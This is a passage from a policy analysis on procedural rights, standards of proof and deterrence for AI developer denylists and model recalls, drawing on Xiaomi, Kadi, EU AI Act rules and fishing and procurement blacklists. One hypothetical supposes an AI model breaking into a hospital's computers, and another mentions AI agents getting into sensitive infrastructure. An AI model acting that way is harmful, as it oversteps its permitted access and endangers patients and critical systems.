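On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, on its list of "Communist Chinese military companies" without explanation. After Xiaomi sued, the Pentagon produced a two-page memo that relied on two facts: the company was investing in AI and fast 5G mobile networks, and its chief executive had received an award for "Outstanding" builders of Chinese socialism.

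In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi. He ruled on 12 March, three days before Americans would have had to stop buying the company's shares. The Pentagon's memo justifying the listing relied on two facts, an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's work on AI and 5G. It misquoted the law and did not explain how these facts met the legal test. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the maker of a chilli sauce. AI and 5G have military uses, but they are also standard in phones. Contreras worried that the Pentagon's reasoning would let it list almost any Chinese technology company. The Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi on 11 May, according to JD Supra.

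The same reasoning would count against listing a developer just because its model is powerful. The authority would have to name the rule, state what the developer did and explain why that broke the rule.

Xiaomi won under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US law on agency decisions, so Contreras did not need to rule on its constitutional claim. The statutory basis matters for foreign developers because the D.C. Circuit has held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional right to due process. A law creating an AI denylist should give every company it can list the same procedural rights.

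### When the name itself does harm

By mid-February 2021, before the investment ban had begun, Xiaomi's shares had fallen 9.5%, wiping about $10 billion off its value, and a large European customer had dropped a planned partnership. Xiaomi could not recover the money by winning in court, because the US government is generally immune from such claims. A later hearing is therefore less useful to a listed company than it was to Eldridge, who could have received his missed benefits.

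Under the US "stigma-plus" doctrine, damage to a reputation does not by itself give anyone a constitutional right to a hearing. The person must also lose a legal right or status. Two Supreme Court cases show the difference:

- In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief posted notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell alcohol to a named woman for a year. The court held that she should have had notice and a hearing.
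- In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police gave shopkeepers a flyer with photographs of "active shoplifters". It included a man whom no court had convicted, but he had no due process claim, because the flyer did not change what he could legally do.

An AI denylist works much like the notices in the liquor shops, but a public register of breaches is closer to the flyer. A company on the register might therefore have no constitutional right to a hearing, even if it lost all its customers. Lawmakers would then have to require a hearing by statute.

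The European Court of Justice gives more weight to reputation. It treats the public suspicion caused by a listing as a serious harm, and says that a judgment annulling the listing can partly repair it. Quietly removing the name does not repair that harm, so if a listing turns out to be wrong, the authority should publish the correction as prominently as the original entry and send it to every intermediary that received the name.

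### What existing procedures offer

| Procedure | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury listing | Usually no warning | The listed party can petition for removal and sue |
| World Bank debarment | A notice with the evidence, and a right to contest it | The Sanctions Board's decision is final |
| EU airline ban | The airline can comment and be heard, with less time in an emergency | The airline can sue in the EU's courts |
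| Recall request under the AI Act | At least 10 working days to be heard, unless the case is urgent | A prompt review if there was no hearing, and access to the EU's courts |

A person or company sanctioned by the US Treasury can petition for removal from the list by arguing that the listing was mistaken or that circumstances have changed. They can also offer remedies, such as replacing directors. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) may refuse a meeting and has no fixed deadline, but it has to give a written decision.

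At the World Bank, a company has 90 days from the notice to contest the case before the Sanctions Board. The Bank usually suspends the company from new contracts in the meantime. This protects the Bank's money, but the company can lose work for many months before anyone hears its defence.

Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* shows that the AI Act simply applies Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product inspections, to providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and tell the company how to appeal. It must normally hear the company before acting. In an emergency it can act at once, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

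The Commission also adopted detailed procedural rules on 20 July 2026. A draft had been open for comment from 12 March to 9 April, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The final text raised this to 21 days. It also grants the following rights:

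- The provider can submit up to 50 pages of argument, plus evidence.
- It gets every document that the findings mention, without business secrets and other confidential material.
- Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents, but may not show them to the provider.
- It can object to an independent expert who has ties to a competitor or lacks the required qualifications.

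The right to object to an expert applies when the Commission has a model evaluated. The other rights apply to proceedings that may end in a fine. A request to recall a model is a separate measure, for which Article 18 guarantees only 10 working days and does not mention access to documents. General EU law may supply some of the missing protections. Still, the written rules oddly give a provider more protection against a fine than against a recall.

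The power to switch off a provider's logs during official tests stops a developer from learning the test questions and training its model to pass them, but it could also leave the developer with no record of its own to check if it disputes the result. The European Commission should keep full logs and give them to the developer's outside experts once the tests are over.

### How certain must the authority be?

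The cases and procedures above use different standards of proof.

| Standard | What it means | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| *Prima facie* | The evidence points to a breach at first sight | The Commission's interim measures |
| More likely than not | The chance is above 50% | World Bank debarment |
| Substantial evidence | A reasonable person could accept the evidence as enough | US court review, as in *Xiaomi* |
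| Sufficiently solid factual basis | The evidence supports at least one reason that would justify the listing alone | EU court review, as in *Kadi* |

The first two are for the officials making a decision, and the others are for judges reviewing it. A "more likely than not" standard seems reasonable for listing a company. Listing an individual ought to require stronger proof, since it can end a career.

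A recall should depend on the size of the danger as well as its probability. A 10% chance that a model helps people make a biological weapon justifies switching it off, while the same chance of punctuation errors does not. The authority should still have to explain the basis for its estimate, because otherwise it could justify any recall by describing a frightening enough danger.

### Stopping a model within hours

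An interim order stops a model while the authority investigates. The law can give the order an expiry date so that it doesn't become permanent by default. US courts can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can bar a named company from dealing in American exports without first hearing from it. That ban lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires interim measures to last for a specified period. The Commission's 2026 rules for AI models let it order interim measures before it opens proceedings and set no time limit on them.

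Expiry dates have drawbacks. A dangerous model could come back because an official missed a deadline, and a regulator could keep renewing an order without learning anything new. A sensible rule would require fresh evidence for each renewal and a judge's approval for any renewal after the second.

Short orders can also expire before a court reviews them. In *Ralls*, the 57-day CFIUS order had already ended, but the judges reviewed it anyway because the company might face another. AI developers would need the same exception, since a two-week order could do a great deal of damage.

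The usual safeguard for an urgent order is a hearing soon afterwards. But customers may have left by then, and officials who have publicly called a model dangerous will be reluctant to admit a mistake. The hearing should therefore take place within days, before a different official. Compensation for careless orders would also help, although a regulator that feared large claims might hesitate when it ought to act. A fund that paid only for clearly unreasonable orders would reduce that risk.

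Authorities should use this emergency procedure sparingly for listings. In 2009 the British Treasury gave Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, no warning before banning British financial firms from dealing with it. The UK Supreme Court quashed the ban in 2013, partly because the Treasury could have given the bank notice and a chance to respond. Kadi's case was different because he could have moved his money if warned. An AI developer could likewise move its weights, but a temporary order not to transfer them would prevent this without listing the developer.

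### Secret and hazardous evidence

The authority does not want the developer to see some evidence, such as a report from a spy or from an employee who fears dismissal. Other evidence is dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon. The authority can usually show the developer such a prompt, because the developer already has the model and needs the prompt to fix it.

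Secret evidence is harder to handle. In Kadi's second case, the European Court of Justice set out what judges should do:

1. The court sees the evidence and decides whether the secrecy is justified.
2. If it is not, and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the court ignores it.
3. If it is, the court looks for a compromise, such as giving the listed person a summary.
4. The court then considers whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.

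The second step discourages officials from labelling evidence secret merely because it is embarrassing. *Ralls* gives less protection, because a US authority can keep evidence from a company by classifying it.

Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person who is not allowed to see it. The main objection is that, once advocates have seen the evidence, they generally may not discuss it with that person. Suppose the evidence includes a message saying that a Larkfield engineer "used the second set of results". The engineer might explain that the first set came from a broken test, but the advocate cannot ask. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a case about detained terrorism suspects, that a person must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. Advocates in AI cases would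 also need technical experts with clearance, who may be hard to find outside the leading developers.

US courts are less used to this arrangement. The digital-rights group EFF (2014) urged a New York court to let lawyers with clearance see secret evidence in a Greek shipping magnate's defamation case. The judge dismissed the case in 2015 to protect state secrets, so the magnate never learned what they were.

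Secret hearings can also turn out to be unnecessary. The UK Supreme Court held one in Bank Mellat's case at the government's request, but concluded that nothing it heard there affected its decision. A judge should therefore ask what the secret evidence would add before agreeing to hear it.

### A case from incident to delisting

The example below is set in an invented country whose AI authority can order recalls and keep a denylist. The precedents come from different legal systems, and not all of them would bind the country's courts.

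| Date | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | A hospital reports that version 3.4 of Larkfield's model marked six urgent letters as routine | Incident reporting, as with other products |
| 6 October | The authority reproduces the fault and orders hospitals to stop using the version for 14 days | *North American Cold Storage*; the EU's interim measures |
| 9 October | A separate official hears Larkfield, which shows that only scanned letters are affected. The official narrows the order | Article 18 |
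| 20 October | The authority renews the order for 14 days, based on new tests | Expiry dates, as in the Digital Services Act |
| 2 November | Independent testers approve version 3.5, and the authority lifts the order | A recall's purpose is to remove the danger |
| 16 November | The authority notifies Larkfield that it may list the company for falsifying a test, and gives it the evidence and 30 days to reply | *Ralls*; *Constantineau* |
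| 18 January 2027 | A panel that took no part in the investigation holds a hearing | The World Bank's Sanctions Board |
| 15 February | The panel publishes its decision, to take effect on 1 March | *Xiaomi*, on adequate reasons |
| 10 March | Larkfield appeals to a court | *Kadi* (2008) |
| 14 June | The court upholds the listing but rejects one of its two reasons | *Kadi* (2013) |
| 1 September | Larkfield applies for delisting | US Treasury petitions |
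| 29 October | The authority delists Larkfield, within a 60-day limit | The deadline in the Ombudsperson procedure |

The recall led to the listing only by accident. While investigating the fault, inspectors found that Larkfield had reported catching 98% of urgent letters in a required test, but its own records showed 91%. If the two figures had matched, the case would have ended on 2 November with a repaired model and no penalty.

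The 16 November notice comes with a temporary order to preserve records and keep the weights where they are. Larkfield has the two weeks between the decision and 1 March to ask a court to suspend the listing before customers have to act on it.

The panel listed Larkfield because it found that the company had falsified the result and that its chief executive had ordered this. The only evidence for the second finding was a former employee's secret statement. A special advocate questioned the employee, but Larkfield saw only a summary of the statement and could not respond to the details. The court gives the statement little weight and rejects the second finding. The test records support the first, which is enough to keep the company on the list. The authority must correct the entry and tell everyone who received it that the accusation against the chief executive lacks adequate support.

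By September, Larkfield has hired a new head of testing and passed two outside audits. The authority accepts this as grounds for delisting the company about 16 months before its entry would have expired. Version 3.5 had been safe since November, but repairing the model was not enough for delisting, because the company was listed for dishonesty.

On appeal, a court could suspend the listing while it considered the case, since Larkfield would lose customers if it stayed listed and suspending the listing would put the public in little immediate danger. The court should be much slower to suspend the recall, because wrongly suspending it could harm patients before the judges ruled.

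The hospitals have an interest in both decisions but may have no right to be heard. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though many of them would have to move. The authority should still consult the hospitals, because they know whether they have enough staff to sort the letters by hand, and Larkfield has little reason to tell the authority that they do.

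## Would a global system deter breaches, or would it be evaded and misused?

Hearings and appeals protect companies from mistaken penalties, but they also make penalties slower and less certain. A company tempted to skip a safety test will consider both how likely a penalty is and how large it would be.

### When a penalty deters

In the simplest economic model, a penalty deters a breach if

p × L > G

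where p is the chance that the company actually suffers the penalty, L is what it would lose and G is what it gains from the breach.

A hypothetical developer has sales of $68 billion a year, four times the $17 billion Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. The other figures are assumptions. The developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, and each dollar of lost sales costs it 50 cents of profit. Any exclusion lasts two years. The developer could gain $1 billion by skipping a required test and launching a model early.

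| Penalty | Loss | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One fine under the AI Act, at 3% of worldwide sales | $2.04 billion | 49% |
| Exclusion from the EU | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Exclusion from every market | $68 billion | 1.5% |

The fine is less than a sixth as large as the loss from exclusion, but it could deter more because officials may be more willing to impose it. Suppose the regulator discovers 30% of such breaches and can prove 70% of those. If it then imposes the fine nine times out of ten, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 × $2.04 billion, or about $386 million. If it instead excludes the company from the EU one time in ten, the expected loss is about $286 million. Neither is enough to outweigh the $1 billion gain.

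Some very severe penalties go largely unused. *Debarment Webinar Summary* (2024), an account of discussions about US government contracting, says there are remarkably few debarments under labour laws that make debarment automatic. One explanation is that debarment may leave a company unable to pay the wages it owes its workers. Officials might similarly hesitate to list an AI developer that hundreds of hospitals rely on.

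Larger fines can't easily make up for a low chance of punishment. The review *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026) cites a 2006 calculation that fines would have had to be 24 times higher to make illegal fishing unprofitable if authorities detected 20% of it, and 74 to 173 times higher if they detected 5 to 10%. Operators often treat the fines as a running cost.

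The model also depends on what the company thinks it could gain. A developer that expects a breach to help it dominate the industry might value that at $100 billion, in which case even exclusion from every market would not deter it. Regulators would then have to prevent the breach, for example by requiring a permit before training.

### What public lists have changed

The best evidence that publicity can deter other companies comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a US regulator, adopted a common rule to issue press releases about violations when the penalty was above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared the effects of penalties just above and just below the cutoff. OSHA had not announced the rule, so companies could not easily stay below the cutoff on purpose,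 and the main difference between the two groups was the publicity.

After a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, and there were fewer serious accidents. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a cautious minimum of 40, so the exact number is uncertain, but it is large by either estimate.

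However, the improvement happened only where unions were strong. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) explains that bad publicity probably gave workers more leverage to demand safer conditions. Engineers at leading AI developers might have similar leverage because they are hard to replace, though nobody has tested this. Publishing breaches seems worth trying before exclusion because it costs little and doesn't cut off any customers.

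Studies of the Financial Action Task Force's grey list measure a different effect, the cost to a country of being listed, and their results vary a lot. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Using a statistical method that selects which other influences on investment to control for, they found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the list. Some earlier studies they review found little or no effect.

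In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) looked for both a sudden change around the date of listing and changes over the surrounding months. They estimate that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their estimate is smaller, perhaps partly because it leaves out much of what investors do before the announcement.

A country that loses foreign money has a reason to reform, and the U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) concludes that listing has driven successful reforms. But Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering, and they cite an argument that it can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI developer could likewise hire a safety director and write a policy without changing how it tests models.

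The best figures on companies come from Brazil. Szerman (2022), in *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment in Public Procurement*, matched about 3,200 business establishments debarred between 2014 and 2016 with similar ones that stayed eligible for public contracts. Debarment reduced an establishment's employment by 47.7% on average and made it 15.1 percentage points more likely to leave the formal economy. Most of the damage came from lost government contracts, and a smaller part from harm to reputation.

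This shows that exclusion harms companies, but not that those that survived became honest. Some establishments that seemed to close may have reopened under a different tax number. Debarment gives a company a stronger reason to reform if it must prove it has reformed before it can return. One company on the World Bank (2026) list faces this condition and must stay out for at least eight years.

### New names and new flags

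Companies can evade a denylist by changing their names, particularly if officials search it by name. *Federal Procurement*, a review of the US government's list of excluded contractors, found in 2004 that about 99% of the records from six agencies had no identification number. A contractor that changed its name could therefore be missed in a search.

*Testimony of POGO's Scott Amey on Using Suspension and Debarment System Effectively* describes 25 cases, found by congressional auditors, in which suspended or debarred companies and individuals won new contracts. Some officials had not checked the list, and others had checked it but the search engine had missed the name. Some contractors had created a new company. The auditors were investigating allegations, so the 25 cases do not show how common this was. In 2010 the agency in charge of the list began requiring an identification number for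 each new company it added, according to GAO's page for *Excluded Parties List System* (2009), which tracks the auditors' recommendations.

Fishing vessels provide a longer record of evasion. In *Adapting to Regional Enforcement*, Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues (2010) collected public records of 72 vessels suspected of carrying out or supporting illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing in the Southern Ocean, mainly for toothfish.

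| Period | Vessels | Recorded changes of name or flag | Prominent flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 31 | 1 | Argentina, Belize, Chile |
| 2000–2004 | 30 | 5 | Uruguay, Russia |
| 2005–2009 | 26 | 26 | Togo, Equatorial Guinea |

As enforcement became stricter, owners registered their ships in countries with weaker governments, many of which did not belong to the commission that manages the fishery. Better patrols probably account for part of the increase in recorded registration changes, because they saw the same ships more often in the last period. Enforcement still had an effect despite the evasion. The estimated illegal catch fell substantially, and the business became more difficult as ports closed to the ships and they landed their catch farther away. Österblom and colleagues could not tell whether the missing ships had stopped fishing illegally or moved elsewhere.

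After the commission that manages Atlantic tuna blacklisted one fleet in 2021, its owners moved it to the Indian Ocean and changed the ships' names and flags. The Scuba News' *Illegal fishing fleet blacklisted in Indian Ocean to safeguard tuna* (2022) reports that its insurers dropped it in March 2022 and the Indian Ocean commission then blacklisted it too. Insurers and ports can more easily turn away a blacklisted ship if they can recognise it under a new name. Mongabay's *Study aims to unmask fishing vessels and owners obscured by loopholes* (2023) reports that since 1987 ships have been able to get an identification number that stays the same when their name or flag changes, but only some countries and fisheries bodies require one.

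A good list also includes a ship's history. The SIOFA (2026) list, which covers fisheries in the southern Indian Ocean, has columns for previous names, previous flags and the real owner. An AI denylist should do the same for companies and their managers, and give each developer a permanent number.

An AI developer has no physical feature, like a ship's hull, that would let an inspector recognise it under a new name, and it can copy its model weights to a new company in minutes. Large-scale training is harder to disguise because it needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Renaming is therefore a smaller problem for a denylist that restricts large training runs than for one that tries to stop a company from selling a finished model.

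### Cautious intermediaries and hidden incidents

Banks often pull back from grey-listed countries without being ordered to, and the damage can outlast the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows returned after delisting. They suggest that banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

In Szerman's study, workers at debarred establishments lost about 22% of their annual earnings, mostly through unemployment. Even people who had left before the debarment appeared to earn 12.2% less afterwards, though this estimate is less certain. So if an authority listed Larkfield, a nurse who had left the company a year earlier might find it harder to get a job.

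Clear exemptions, and legal protection for businesses that rely on them, would reduce overcaution, but the grey-list figures suggest that some damage would continue after delisting. An authority could require large cloud providers to report which customers they refused because of the list and which they accepted back after delisting. The reports would show how much the list was harming companies that were not on it, and if the harm was large, the authority could reserve listing for fewer breaches.

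Companies may also hide incidents to stay off the list. Suppose the developer in the first example discovers that one of its models has broken into a hospital's computers. If it says nothing, there is a 10.5% chance that the authority will discover the incident, prove what happened and exclude the company from the EU, so its expected loss is 0.105 × $13.6 billion, or about $1.4 billion. If reporting the break-in leads to certain exclusion, the company loses the full $13.6 billion, so it has a strong financial reason to keep quiet. If reporting instead costs it only $200 million in repairs and compensation, it does better by reporting.

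The threat of listing can encourage developers to report incidents if prompt reports earn leniency, but a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model should not escape a penalty by reporting it quickly. Staff also need a safe way to report incidents that their managers do not, because managers have much less reason to hide an incident that is likely to come out anyway.

### State laboratories, rival lists and political use

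A government laboratory that builds models for its own army has few customers to lose. It can buy chips through other agencies, and its government is unlikely to enforce a foreign listing against it. A denylist could still cover private suppliers that also want to sell abroad, but it would do little to deter the laboratory itself. Restraining state laboratories would require an agreement between governments.

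Governments also protect their companies. Le Billon and colleagues report that diplomatic pressure from home governments helps industrial fishing fleets avoid enforcement. They also say that trade measures against illegal fishing mostly target developing countries, which may favor large companies because they can more easily avoid the controls or cope with them. An AI denylist could similarly list a small developer in Kenya for incomplete paperwork and omit a much more dangerous one in California or Hangzhou.

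If one country lists another's developers, the other may respond with its own list. After the United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, so it could retaliate by letting the ban resume. A business in Brazil or Indonesia could face two lists, each forbidding it to deal with developers that the other permits.

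Common written criteria would give other governments a little less reason to see the list as a trade weapon. It would help more if the countries running the list used it against their own companies, preferably with a developer from a member country among the first entries.

The Pentagon's listing of Anthropic shows the danger of political misuse. A California judge found that the listing was punishment for public criticism, though the appeals court in Washington disagreed. In June 2026, President Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Under such a policy, a company could lose government work for keeping a safety restriction.

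Officials can also exclude many people at once. *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Small Business Administration suspended nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota at the end of 2025 for "suspected fraudulent activity". In late January 2026 it suspended more than 1,000 firms from a business development programme. Officials would struggle to give thousands of people a proper individual hearing before such a decision.

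Contract disputes, public statements and general doubts about a company's loyalty should therefore not be grounds for listing on a safety denylist. Competitors should be able to submit evidence but not vote on listings. A government could still misuse its own national list, but the misuse would be less likely to spread abroad if foreign authorities checked each entry before enforcing it.

### Who could run it?

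The United States and China could each keep its own developers off a UN Security Council list. Tanner and colleagues report that, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, these two countries have roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The list would therefore probably leave out most of the important developers.

A new treaty body could have better rules, but governments would first have to agree to create one. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging, none of which concerns penalties: AI's promise and wider effects, unequal access to it, human rights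 and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

Tanner and colleagues say that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, which it could use to help countries agree on what counts as an AI incident.

China is promoting a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group with 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals. Each could exclude outsiders more easily than a UN body could. But if either group ran a safety list, the other side would probably regard it as economic warfare.

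A coalition whose members honour each other's decisions is more realistic. The development banks already do this. In the same year that they agreed to do so, the World Bank announced its first debarments that the others could enforce (Leonzon, 2010, *World Bank debars 2 firms, announces first cross debarments*). Some fisheries bodies also copy entries from each other's lists, but Oceana, a conservation group, points out that not all of them do, so a ship on one body's list may continue to fish in waters managed by another.

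An AI coalition without the United States or China would control at most about a tenth of the computing power in those 500 supercomputers. It could still refuse to buy from listed developers, which would matter if its members included large markets. In the first example, exclusion from the EU alone cost the developer more than six times as much as a fine. The more immediate obstacle is that few AI authorities can make binding decisions, so members would not have many decisions from one another to honour. Once every member's laws prohibit the same one or two breaches, such as falsifying a required safety test, the coalition could start with those.

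Countries could share alerts even if they cannot agree on penalties. An alert would identify the model and version, describe the dangerous behaviour and explain how to reproduce it. Each country would then decide whether to warn users, restrict the model or do nothing. Shared alerts would not directly deter a dishonest developer, but they would make discovery more likely in every country that has its own penalties.

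Alerts are also the option closest to what the United States and China have accepted. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

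The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

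Even the incident channel needs more work. The investor Stephen Wu asked in the same article whether the agreement would define an incident and who would be at each end of the line. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on what they learn.

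Still, both governments have a selfish reason to use it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes, gives the example of AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A government might be embarrassed to send a prompt alert about a model from one of its own companies, but saying nothing could be much more dangerous.
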